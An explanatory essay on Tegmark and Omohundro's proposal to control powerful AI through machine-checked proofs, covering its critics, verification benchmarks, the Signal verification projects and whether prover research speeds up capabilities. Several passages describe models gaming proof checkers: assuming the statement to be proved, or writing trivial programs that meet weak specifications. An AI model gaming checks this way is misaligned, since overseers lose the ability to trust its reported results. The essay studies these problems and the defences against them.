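# Tegmark and Omohundro's provably safe systems and the charge that they speed up AI capabilities

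## What Tegmark and Omohundro proposed, and why they call it the only path

Provably safe AI is a strategy for keeping powerful AI systems under human control with mathematical proof. People state precisely what a machine may and may not do, an AI writes the software together with a proof that it complies, and nothing runs or acts until a small, simple program has checked the proof. The plan needs AI that is very good at proving theorems. Proving theorems takes reasoning, which is much of what makes an AI powerful, so developing that AI could also make AI more dangerous.

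Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two physicists who moved into AI research, published the plan on 5 September 2023 in *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. According to The Decoder's news report on the paper, *In their quest for AGI safety, researchers are turning to mathematical proof*, Omohundro was founder and chief executive of a startup, Beneficial AI Research, and Tegmark was an initiator of the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in AI development. Tegmark works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* page lists him as the institute's founder and chair and Meia Chita-Tegmark as its board secretary. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark also co-founded the Beneficial AI Foundation (BAIF),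 a non-profit that builds tools for AI-assisted verification and is separate from Omohundro's company.

### Specifications, proofs and checkers

A formal specification is a statement, in a precise logical language, of what a program or device must and must not do. For a program that sorts lists, it might require that the output be in ascending order and contain exactly the items in the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would meet the specification, since an empty list is never out of order.

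A formal proof that a program is correct is a sequence of steps, each justified by a rule of logic, ending in the statement that the program meets its specification on every possible input. Testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Proving programs or devices correct in this way is called formal verification.

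A proof can be extremely hard to find but easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker of about 300 lines of code. Someone who understands the specification and trusts the checker does not have to understand the proof or the program, or trust whoever wrote them. Because intelligence cannot make an invalid proof valid, this holds even if a hostile superintelligence wrote the proof.

### From trained network to hardware that refuses

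The plan has three stages. First, AI discovers useful algorithms and knowledge, as neural networks already do when they learn to translate or to recognise images. AI then rewrites what it has discovered as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it will meet its specification. George Necula introduced this idea in a 1998 thesis, for much more modest properties than AI safety. Humans write the specification, and AI helps them notice what they have left out. Finally, a worldwide industry standard requires makers of powerful chips and operating systems to build products that run code only after checking its proof, with stricter specifications where the risk is greater. Tegmark and Omohundro call such equipment provably compliant hardware.

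The same idea applies to physical actions as well as to running code. A provable contract is a formal rule, enforced by secure hardware, that must be shown to hold before a physical action goes ahead. It is modelled on the blockchain "smart contract", code that releases a payment when certain conditions hold, but it might govern a drone, a robot or a chip factory. The hardware would have tamper sensors and would erase its cryptographic keys if somebody tried to open it. Provable meta-contracts constrain how anyone may create or amend a contract. They might set a voting procedure for amendments or require every contract to respect local law. Meta-contracts at the top of the hierarchy might encode basic human values.

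Tegmark and Omohundro would first protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then the chips that run AI and the factories and supply chains that produce them. They say that control of the chip sector could limit how fast frontier AI advances. Their plan therefore includes a way to slow AI progress as well as a demand for stronger provers, but only the first depends on a worldwide hardware standard.

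Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, because the insides of a language model look far too messy to verify. They acknowledge that this view is controversial. Neural networks learn well, they argue, because small changes to their parameters produce smooth changes in their output, so training can follow a gradient downhill. Once training has ended, the network is only one of many ways to carry out the computation, and ordinary software that does the same job need not be slower. The Beneficial AI Foundation gave the same core idea in a notice recruiting a research scientist to work with Tegmark. It proposed leaving out the untrusted network and deploying verified, AI-written code that implements what machines have learned.

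There are two ways to get the knowledge out of a trained network. A language model can write the program directly, or a second AI can recover the algorithm inside the network using mechanistic interpretability (the study of how networks compute their outputs). Tegmark and Omohundro concede that a language model may need AGI-level intelligence to turn all of its own tacit knowledge into code, in which case the protection would arrive only after the AGI it is meant to protect against. Training is also a problem, because an unproven network has to run during training on the same chips that are supposed to run only proven code. One could perhaps prove that the training run is sealed off from the world, but that is hard to specify, and the paper does not work out how.

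### The DNA synthesis machine

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the plan with a hypothetical bioterrorist attack. A group uses AI to design a lethal virus, hires a laboratory to synthesise the DNA, and releases the virus from drones. The plan would put a barrier at every stage, because the design software, the chips running it, the synthesis machine and the drones would each work only when given a proof of safety.

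The 2023 text describes design software that would produce only what was "provably safe for humans", and critics took this to mean that somebody would have to prove that an arbitrary stretch of DNA cannot hurt anyone. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, called that "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. In January 2025 Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had never proposed such a thing. He said a biosafety board would draw up a list of allowed sequences, and a gatekeeper, a checker placed between the untrusted AI and the machine, would only enforce it.

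On this reading the specification is short: for every sequence *s*, the machine synthesises *s* only if *s* is in the list *L*. A program that looks up each order in a list is easy to write and prove correct. The remaining work is to show that the hardware lets nobody access the chemistry without going through the program.

The clarification makes the example feasible but much narrower. The biological judgment now lies entirely in choosing the list *L*, and the proof doesn't establish whether the board chose well. Someone might order several harmless fragments, each on the list, and join them at home into something harmful. A list of known sequences also hinders research, which is largely about new ones. Hatfield-Dodds has set a similar problem as an exercise, which is to specify safety for a biology laboratory so that it blocks dangerous outcomes but not the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist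 concerned with biosecurity. A machine that provably obeyed even an imperfect list would still improve on today's machines, which Omohundro notes will synthesise anything for anybody.

### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark had the intuition that proof was necessary before the paper argued for it. On a page about his reasons for working on AI risk, he wrote that he would trust a superintelligence only if he could prove it beneficial, because "no matter how smart it is, it can't do the impossible". That supports proof as one path. For the stronger claim that it is the only path, the paper's argument rests on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which is distinct from his more famous incompleteness theorems.

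Let *T* be a set of axioms describing a system, and let φ be a safety property, such as never opening a certain valve. A model of *T* is any structure in which the axioms hold. Gödel's completeness theorem states that if φ is true in every model of *T*, then φ can be proved from *T*. Equivalently, if φ has no proof, it is false in some model of *T*. In general, that model might have no bearing on the actual machine, but Tegmark and Omohundro appeal to the fact that computers are finite. A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2^*n* states, so its axioms can describe it exactly, and a model in which φ fails is then a real sequence of states that ends with the valve open. They conclude that a safety property with no proof can be violated, that a sufficiently powerful AI may well discover how, and that the violation will happen if that AI is malicious or a malicious person controls it.

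Their argument also covers infrastructure that happens to be safe even though nobody has written out the proof. People would have to rely on evidence of its safety, which a clever adversary can fake.

For a finite machine that the axioms describe correctly, it is sound to conclude that a violation exists if there is no proof of safety of any length. But the theorem guarantees only that a true safety claim has a proof, and it puts no useful limit on how long that proof is. One gigabyte of memory has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, a number with some 2.4 billion digits, and a proof that went through them one by one would be finite but impossible to complete in practice. Real programs often have far shorter proofs because people build them from regular parts, and Tegmark and Omohundro reasonably count on that, but a short proof is not guaranteed. One very simple safety claim is that no input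 to a given logic circuit produces a forbidden output. If every true claim of this kind had a proof whose length grew only polynomially with the size of the circuit, then NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

A system can be safe even if nobody ever finds a proof that it is. A failed search for a proof may mean that the system is unsafe, but it may also mean that the proof is too long, the prover is too weak, or the property to be proved is stricter than safety requires. The failure alone doesn't show which of these is true. The paper's argument depends on it doing so, because in practice people will know only that they haven't found a proof, never that none exists.

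The argument that an adversary will find any violation that exists is also weaker than it looks. The plan's provable contracts rely on digital signatures. For any signature scheme in ordinary use, some string of bits is a valid forgery, so the statement that no forgery is possible is false and cannot be proved. The scheme still protects people because, cryptographers assume, finding that string would take an infeasible amount of computation. If adversaries could be expected to exploit every flaw that exists, the cryptography that the proposal depends on would be unsafe too.

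A proof about a machine relies on axioms, *T*, that describe the machine, and those axioms may be wrong. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for stopping the race to superintelligence, illustrates this with the "rowhammer" attack. Suppose one has proved from the circuit diagram that a program cannot alter memory cell 2. An attacker can still change it by rapidly rewriting cells 1 and 3 on either side, which disturbs cell 2 electromagnetically. The proof is valid, but the circuit diagram does not account for this interference.

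Omohundro draws the opposite lesson from rowhammer. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) lists projects that would advance the plan, and in the discussion beneath it he suggested that a full cure for rowhammer would probably need a formal model of the memory chip that includes its electromagnetic and material physics. He also wrote that any formal security claim holds relative to a specified class of attackers, and that for the most critical infrastructure this class should be every agent that obeys the laws of physics. This position is coherent but very ambitious, because it replaces a model of the circuit with a model of everything physical that might influence the circuit, and people can get that model wrong too.

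The part of the argument that survives supports a policy of refusing to run potentially dangerous systems without a proof of safety, because a mistake could do so much harm. Some safe systems would be refused too. This policy does not depend on Gödel's results, and it does not show that every other approach must fail. Within a year, Tegmark and Omohundro also weakened their claim that this was the only path. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper they wrote with a larger group, acknowledged that its family of methods "may not be the only route" to quantitative safety guarantees. This concedes little, because the alternative it named, extracting readable policies from networks by mechanistic interpretability, was already part of the 2023 plan.

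### Who can write the specification?

Most critics have focused on the specification rather than on Gödel's theorems. Early readers of the paper asked how anyone would state "refuse to help terrorists spread harmful viruses" as a condition on a program's inputs and outputs. Nobody has a formal definition of "harmful virus", still less of "help". Even for "this image shows a dog", the best available definition in terms of pixel values is the function a trained network computes, and using that function as the specification means trusting the network after all.

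Hatfield-Dodds generalises the point by distinguishing the properties people care about, the specification meant to ensure them, the program, and the reality in which the program runs. He finds a gap between each and the next. Formal proof closes the gap between specification and program. If safety also depends on a model of the world, somebody has to show that the model matches the world, so in his view the problem has only "moved around". He would rather put the effort directly into asking what could go wrong, though he still wants verification to be one of the methods used. Existing practice fits his view. NASA's engineers formally checked software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but this did not assure them that the landing would succeed, only that the code was sound.

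Experience in cryptography supports the same conclusion. A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list who had worked on provable security recalled that designs with security proofs regularly fail, even after decades of refinement, because the proof contains an error or the formal definition of "secure" missed something. Machine checking eliminates errors in the proof but doesn't fix gaps in the definition.

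Omohundro replies that coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes. Such rules would forbid programs from reading outside their allotted memory or leaking private data, and forbid vehicles and robots from crashing into things or harming people. He expects the first contracts to be machine-checkable versions of existing rules, such as those for biohazard laboratories, with subtler ones to follow. The 2023 paper also suggests contracts under which a chip would stop working after a fixed date, outside a certain territory, or when a regulator stops sending it cryptographic tokens.

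The reply is persuasive for only some of these rules. "No access outside allotted memory" and "no tokens, no computation" are short in formal logic as well as in English, and it is easy to see how such rules could restrain an AI that nobody understands. "Do not harm people" is short only in English. Coarse rules are therefore enough only if the ones that are short in logic can cover the catastrophes that matter, and neither side has shown much about that beyond examples. Omohundro's case looks strongest where an AI has to act through a physical bottleneck, such as a synthesis machine or a chip, because a rule can forbid everything except a list of permitted actions, but an AI that persuades people doesn't have to go through one.

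### The bet on an unpickable lock

The eighth project on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list is a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. The project would formalise the lock and the ways of picking it, then verify a design against them. In August 2024 Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet money that nobody would attempt it, or that the attempt would fail in design, in manufacture or when a lockpicker tried the lock. He called the project "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". The description fits because a lock is about the simplest security device there is, yet a proof about one has to account for metal, friction and an inventive opponent.

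Omohundro declined. He was not into betting, he wrote, and was saying that the projects *should* happen, not that they would. Goldhaber accepted, putting up $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Their terms run as follows:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design for a mechanical lock, if the verification does not establish that the lock resists mechanical picking, or if fewer than three consistent copies exist.
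- Should such a lock exist, Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 if experts have made credible attempts to pick it and failed. One success gives the bet to Hatfield-Dodds.
- If it is unclear whether anyone produced the lock, or nobody credible tried to pick it, each gives half his stake to charity.
- The design must allow at least a thousand distinct unpickable keys, and the lockpickers get to study it beforehand.

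Raemon, a member of the team that runs the forum LessWrong, agreed to arbitrate and expected to defer to a majority vote of that team. Another commenter had wanted "picking" defined in advance. The reply was that finding an adequate definition is a large part of the project's difficulty, so the arbiter should judge whatever definition the proof uses.

About six months later, Goldhaber reported that his probability of winning had fallen below 10%. He had expected at least one project joining formal methods to physical devices to have started by then, and none had. At those stakes he needs about a 9% chance of winning to break even, so by his own estimate the bet had become at best roughly fair. He was unsure how much progress better AI alone might bring, so he did not concede.

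A win for Hatfield-Dodds on the first deadline would be ambiguous, because the terms don't distinguish between nobody trying to build the lock and nobody being able to. It would count against the forecast that AI would soon make proofs easy to produce, first for software and then for physical things, but much less against the possibility of a proof about a lock. As of early December 2026, the thread records no verified design or settlement, and the first deadline is at the end of the month.

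## How AI writes the proofs and a small program checks them

For software, the forecast behind the bet on the lock is coming true quickly: AI is making proofs much easier to produce. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the making of proof-carrying code into four steps, and they give AI most of the work but not all of it:

1. Discover the algorithm and the knowledge it needs. Machine learning does this. By 2023 it had already produced better translators and image generators than anyone knew how to program by hand.
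2. Write the specification. People do this, with help from AI.
3. Write code that meets the specification. AI does this.
4. Prove that the code meets the specification. AI does this too.

In 2023 the last two steps were the hard ones. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, had spent about twenty person-years proving fewer than 10,000 lines of code correct. Doing the two steps together is often better, because a programmer who also has to supply the proof can choose a design that makes the proof simple.

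An AI that nobody trusts can do steps 3 and 4, since the checker will reject any program whose proof does not go through. But it must not write the checker. If the checker had a hidden flaw that let through a proof that 0 = 1, anyone who knew about the flaw could "prove" that any program was safe, because everything follows from a contradiction. The checker should therefore be short enough for people to read in full, and it helps to have several checkers written by different people. Lean follows this design. Its chief architect, de Moura (2026), describes in *Lean* a small trusted core whose proofs users can export and check independently. People also keep control of the specification, because whoever writes it decides what the proof is about.

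### Hard to find, cheap to check

A formal proof is a string of symbols. If each symbol is a 0 or a 1, there are 2^*n* strings of length *n*, so every extra symbol doubles the number of candidates. Checking one candidate is routine. The 300-line checker that Tegmark and Omohundro cite is a Python program for Metamath, a language in which each step of a proof names an axiom or an earlier theorem and gives the expressions to substitute for its variables. The checker makes the substitutions and confirms, symbol by symbol, that earlier steps have established what the current step requires. It can check any proof in standard set theory, and its running time is linear, so a proof twice as long takes about twice as long to check.

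Finding proofs is therefore a search problem, and dividing the search makes it manageable. A blind search for a 40-bit proof has to go through up to 2^40 candidates, about 1.1 trillion, which takes almost 13 days at a million checks per second. If somebody knows a halfway statement that has a 20-bit proof and from which another 20 bits lead to the goal, two searches of up to 2^20 candidates each are enough. Together they involve at most about 2.1 million candidates, which take about two seconds to check. In general, for a proof of 2*n* bits, knowing the halfway statement reduces the maximum number of candidates from 2^(2*n*) to 2^*n* + 2^*n*.

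Dividing the proof this way requires knowing the halfway statement. If that statement is also 20 bits long and the search has to try every possibility, there are 2^20 statements to try and 2^21 candidates to check for each. The total is 2^41, twice as many as without dividing the problem. Dividing therefore shortens the search only if there is good judgment about which intermediate claims are worth proving. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to supply that judgment, because a good programmer already has an informal argument for why each part of a program works, and a model can use such an argument as the plan for a formal proof. Recent progress also supported their expectation, as the share of Metamath theorems that AI could prove unaided had risen from 56.5% in 2020 to 82.6% in 2022.

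### A sorting function, specified and proved

Sorting is small enough to show all of this at once. Call the input list *xs* and the output list *ys*. The specification has two clauses:

- Order: if position *i* comes before position *j* in *ys*, then *ys*[*i*] ≤ *ys*[*j*].
- Same items: every value occurs in *ys* exactly as many times as in *xs*.

Insertion sort is one program that meets it. Given an empty list, it returns the empty list. Given a list that starts with *x*, it sorts the rest, then puts *x* in front of the first item that is at least as large, or at the end if there is no such item. For [3, 1, 3], it sorts the last item to get [3], inserts 1 to get [1, 3], and inserts 3 to get [1, 3, 3].

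The proof has to cover every list, and there are infinitely many, so it uses induction on length. It needs two lemmas. The first is that inserting *x* in this way into an ordered list leaves the list ordered, because everything before *x* is smaller and everything after it is at least as large. The second is that insertion adds exactly one copy of *x* and changes no other count. The empty list satisfies both clauses, and if the program handles every list of *n* items correctly, the lemmas show that it also handles every list of *n* + 1 correctly. The program always finishes, since each call works on a shorter list than the last. The lemmas play the same role as the halfway statements in the previous example, since each is easy to prove once somebody has thought of it.

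Without the second clause, a program that always returns an empty list would pass, with a one-line proof. Smaller omissions are harder to spot. If the second clause required only that the same values appear in both lists, without counting them, a program could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. If those numbers were payments, one would be lost. Even the full specification doesn't limit running time, so a program that tries every ordering until it finds the right one also meets it, although 20 different items have about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings.

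### Where the code comes from

Tegmark and Omohundro describe two sources of code. The first is a language model, which can write a sorting program directly because sorting can be specified in two lines. Nearly all the measured progress concerns this source. The second is mechanistic interpretability, which is for tasks that a trained network can do but nobody knows how to program.

As a modest first test of the second source, the 2023 paper proposed training a network on unsorted lists and their sorted versions, then seeing whether an automatic tool given only the network could recover the sorting algorithm. Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues tried something close to this in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). Their method turned recurrent networks (which read their input one item at a time) into Python programs, and it succeeded on 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. The networks were tiny,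 and a person could have programmed the tasks anyway. Nobody has extracted a verified program with the abilities of a large language model.

This leaves a gap between step 1 and step 3 that better provers alone don't close. AI can increasingly write proved code for tasks that people know how to specify, but the 2023 plan also requires replacing the powerful network itself. For most of what such a network does, nobody has extracted an algorithm or written a specification to check one against. For instance, nobody has a formal definition of a good translation.

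### What the benchmarks measured

DafnyBench, which Chloe Loughridge, Tegmark and others published in 2024, tests only step 4. It has 782 programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove code correct automatically but often needs hints, such as a condition that stays true on every pass through a loop. The model gets the program and its specification and must supply the hints. The best score in June 2024 was 68%, by Claude 3 Opus. A little over a year later, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with the original prompts in *A benchmark for vericoding*. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 89%, and 96% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the models they tried. The 89% is the fair comparison with the earlier 68%, since both are scores for a single model.

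The new benchmark, from the Beneficial AI Foundation and MIT, tests steps 3 and 4 together. Tegmark calls this task vericoding. The model receives a formal specification and has to write both the program and its proof. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 passed quality checks. Bursuc and colleagues took them from older benchmarks, programming puzzles and the documentation of mathematical software, often using AI to translate them from one language to another. They tested nine off-the-shelf models. Each model filled in the blanks in a file, a script checked for cheating, and the proof system checked the result. If the result failed, the model received the error messages and tried again, with five attempts allowed for most tasks.

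| Proof system | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus (for Rust) | 44% | 31% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 18% (GPT-5) |

For the middle column, nine models made a total of at least 45 attempts at each task. With ordinary code, that would be a dubious way to measure success, because somebody would still have to find out which attempt was right. Here the checker does that, so anyone willing to pay for nine models can achieve the higher figure.

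The differences between the rows are due partly to the languages and the way the models were tested. Dafny and Verus pass most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, while in Lean the author has to direct the proof. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models had practised Lean mostly on mathematics, and they note that a human user watches the state of a Lean proof constantly, whereas their models saw it only five times. But anyone who relies on a Dafny proof has to trust its solver, which runs to hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Lean had the lowest scores, but it is the closest of the three to the small checker that the 2023 plan calls for.

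An accepted proof did not always show that the program did what was intended. The script that checked for cheating had to look for commands that make the system assume what it should prove, and for attempts to replace the specification with one that is trivially true. The researchers read a random sample of successes and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. When a specification was weak, the models often produced a trivial program that met it, as in the sorting example. Most of the tasks also had solutions under 100 lines, and success rates fell as solutions got longer.

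Evaluators have since become stricter. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026), a Lean proof counts only if it passes five checks. One confirms that the proof uses no axioms beyond those supplied with the task, since a model could otherwise add the statement it was asked to prove as an axiom. Two others screen for proofs that pass every mechanical test but aren't genuine.

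### From short functions to working software

More telling evidence came in February 2026, when a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the new code correct. De Moura quotes the reaction that this "was not expected to be possible yet". The value of such a proof again depends on the specification. The obvious specification for a compression library is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, but a program that never compresses anything would also meet it.

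Verification has also become much faster for specialists. The Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, described a proof about part of the programming language Move that took 27 working days with AI. The estimate without AI was five to six months, which implies a reduction in time of roughly four-fifths, though no second team did the proof without AI for comparison.

Cryptographic code has often been chosen for verification because it is short, important and unusually easy to specify. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes work on SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. The researchers used Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust programs into Lean, where people and AI can prove things about them. They verified Rust code already in use, including implementations of the hash function SHA-3 and the post-quantum scheme ML-KEM,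 and found minor flaws. They also explored having AI agents write the code and the proof together for new algorithms and optimisations.

Other groups divide the work as the 2023 plan does. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes a project on another compression library in which AI agents write and repair the proofs. The agents may also suggest changes to a specification, but a person has to approve each change before they can use it. The core of Rocq, a proof system comparable to Lean, checks all the proofs. The agents completed proofs for 22 functions, and the work exposed a place where the code does arithmetic on null pointers, which the C language leaves undefined. The proofs cover only memory safety, so they don't establish that the library decompresses files correctly.

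### Signal Shot

The Beneficial AI Foundation's largest test of the approach is Signal Shot, a public project to verify the encryption in the messaging app Signal. The foundation launched it with Signal and the Lean FRO at a workshop in Paris on 20 April 2026. Cryspen, a verification company that intends to contribute, describes it in the post *Software Verification in Lean* (2026) as a challenge to the community to verify both the protocol and the app. Runtime Verification, another verification company that plans to take part, says in *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* that the programme is funding the proof.

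The launch slides, Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, set out the stages:

- Stage 1A concerns the protocols on paper. Contributors model each protocol and its attackers abstractly and prove that it is secure. The protocols include the handshake by which two phones agree on a first secret key, and the "ratchet" that keeps changing the key as the conversation goes on.
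- Stage 1B concerns the code. Aeneas translates Signal's Rust functions into Lean, and contributors prove that each one computes what it should.
- Stage 2 connects the two, by showing that the functions carry out the protocols.
- Stage 3 covers the management of whole sessions and the security of the protocols when they run in combination.

Stage 2 is what makes the others worth having. Without it, Signal could have a secure design and code that faithfully does something else.

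The slides also show an example of one of these specifications. Signal's cryptography needs arithmetic on numbers far too big for a processor to handle in one piece, so the code stores each number as five 64-bit parts. One function reduces such a number to a manageable size without changing its remainder when divided by a fixed prime *p*. Its specification requires that the output leave the same remainder as the input and that the output and each of its five parts stay below set limits. The limits are needed because numbers of very different sizes can leave the same remainder. If *p* were 7 and the input 23, outputs of 2, 9 and 7,000,002 would all leave the right one. The code is optimised for speed, and it is hard to tell from reading it that it works.

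In Signal Shot, people write the specifications, coding agents can write the proofs, and Lean checks the proofs. People then review the proofs to make sure they are readable, fast to check and easy to maintain when the code changes. The foundation built VeriLib, a set of tools that tracks which functions call which others, what each function's specification is and whether anyone has proved it. VeriLib also lists every place where a proof assumes something instead of proving it.

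An earlier project gives an idea of how much work this involves. The foundation has been using Verus on curve25519-dalek, the Rust library that contains the five-part arithmetic. The Beneficial AI Foundation's undated progress page, *Formally Verifying Dalek Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, lists 607 functions. People had written specifications for 84 of them, and 43 of those had complete proofs. Some of the other functions may not need specifications, but on these figures, writing specifications, which people do, was at least as far behind as writing proofs, which AI can do. When Signal Shot launched, the foundation was asking volunteers for help with both.

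Google DeepMind then did much of the same work in four weeks. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 10 November 2026) announced that AI agents using a system called AlphaProof Code had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections in Lean, down to machine instructions. It puts the proof at over three million lines, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million. Because the proof is about the compiled program, it does not depend on the Rust compiler or on a translation by Aeneas, but it does depend on an accurate description of what each machine instruction does.

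The agents found no new flaws. That alone would be weak evidence, since a faulty method would also find none, but DeepMind also tried older versions of Signal with known vulnerabilities. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a WIRED report that the system identified those vulnerabilities and showed that the old versions could not pass. Human experts decided what to prove. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) cites DeepMind's figure that only about 1% of the code needed human review.

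This is the best evidence so far that AI can do step 4 on software that matters. But DeepMind verified only a small program built around Signal's library for one-to-one messages, and VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists group chats, the phone apps and key generation among the things left out. A phone that chose predictable keys would be easy to spy on even if the whole proof was valid. Signal Shot, whose announced target includes the app, still has to verify those parts. It also aims for proofs that people can maintain, a different goal from producing millions of lines in a month.

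The two efforts are also connected through CSLib, a shared Lean library for computer science. Signal Shot builds on CSLib, and according to the Lean FRO, Kohli and Chaudhuri both sit on its steering committee.

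## How work on AI provers could make AI more capable in general

The charge against provably safe AI is that work meant to contain powerful AI may help to create it. To prove something hard, an AI has to plan a long argument, notice where it breaks and repair it, and the same skills help with writing software, doing science and designing better AI. Google DeepMind, whose agents verified Signal's core code in four weeks, also builds some of the most capable general-purpose AI in the world. Any AI company can use a better prover as soon as it exists, but the protection that Tegmark and Omohundro promise would probably take longer, because it also needs specifications, secure hardware and a worldwide standard. If the standard never comes, the world could end up with stronger AI and little of the protection.

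### Who makes the charge

In 2021 Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote that "good" theorem proving was "a hair's breadth away from full AGI already". If he was right, trying to build a good prover is close to trying to build AGI. But Soares was explaining why AGI might come soon, not telling people to avoid work on provers.

Work on AI provers might break a rule that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside set out in their 2022 essays on pragmatic AI safety. They use "capabilities externality" to mean a gain in general AI ability that is a side effect of safety research. They count reasoning, planning and optimisation as general abilities, and they want researchers to measure how much a safety method improves these as well as safety. They give the example of image classifiers. More accurate classifiers also tend to be better at spotting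 anomalous images, so a researcher can report progress on safety just by building a better classifier. Hendrycks and Woodside want methods that improve safety more than the gain in general ability would predict. They also reject working on general capabilities for years in order to start on a safety problem afterwards, although they allow that this might be worthwhile if safety research could advance in no other way.

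Soares, Hendrycks and Woodside all wrote before the 2023 paper, and their arguments were about AI progress and safety research in general. Yudkowsky answered Omohundro directly in a September 2021 discussion, where Omohundro outlined an early version of the plan, but he raised a different objection. He doubted that anything provable about a huge neural network would bear on whether it killed people. To apply the general arguments to this plan, a critic has to show that gains in proving spread to other abilities. They could spread through training, published materials, or the plan's own need for stronger AI.

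### The checker as a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check of correctness. For proofs, the model proposes a proof, a proof checker accepts or rejects it, and training reinforces whatever led to acceptance.

One common training method compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and the checker accepts two. Accepted attempts score 1 and rejected ones 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The method subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each accepted attempt +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. Training then makes the text of the accepted attempts more likely and that of the rejected ones less likely. Nobody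 has to read the attempts, so feedback is limited mainly by computing power and the number of problems. But if all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

A weak model gets little from a proof checker. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) asked models with 7 billion parameters to write Lean proofs alongside their ordinary reasoning. Few of the proofs compiled, and those that did had little to do with the reasoning. The researchers instead had the model state each step in a simple fixed format that an automatic prover could check.

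Giving partial credit is another way around the problem, and it is possible because a verifier reports which parts of a proof failed. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on DafnyBench tasks and tested it on tasks they had held back. Before training, it wrote verified programs for 66.1% of the held-back tasks. Training with a pass-or-fail reward raised that to 71.0%, and training with a reward for each part proved raised it to 93.5%. To prevent cheating, they scored a model lower for assuming what it was supposed to prove than for submitting nothing.

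A rise in reward can mislead even when it looks genuine. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that quickly learned to earn reward from the Dafny verifier, and cautions that its rising reward measures success at satisfying the verifier, "not necessarily semantic progress on the original tasks".

### Does practice at proof improve other reasoning?

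The best evidence of wide transfer comes from ordinary mathematics. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models that did well in mathematics and found that, for most of them, the gains had not transferred to other subjects. They then trained one base model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, once by having it imitate a stronger model's worked solutions and once by rewarding it when its own attempts reached correct final answers.

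| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Questions about planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics also made the model better at science and programming, as we would expect if the charge were right. Some of the gain is probably less impressive than it looks. Both kinds of training raised the planning score from about 11 to well over 60, most likely because the untrained model often failed to give its answer in a usable form. More importantly, the model was rewarded for final answers such as "42", and the experiment didn't involve Lean, Dafny or any formal proof.

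Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLogic*, did put Lean into the reward. Their task was to decide whether a statement is true, false or undetermined given some premises, and the model, Qwen3-8B, had to argue each possibility and supply Lean proofs for "true" and "false". Its average accuracy changed as follows:

- With the problems in ordinary language and no training, it scored 80.7%.
- Giving it Lean versions of the problems raised this to 90.0%.
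- Training with random rewards, which carry no information, raised it to 91.9%.
- Rewarding correct final answers raised it to 92.7%.
- Adding separate rewards for each line of argument, including Lean's verdict on the proofs, raised it to 93.7%.

The gain from the last step is about 16 of the 1,700 test questions, and Lean's check was only one part of the added reward. The random rewards produced most of the gain that real rewards did, which is a reason for caution about the mathematics experiment too. Huan and colleagues also used a Qwen model, and they compared reinforcement learning with imitation but not with random rewards.

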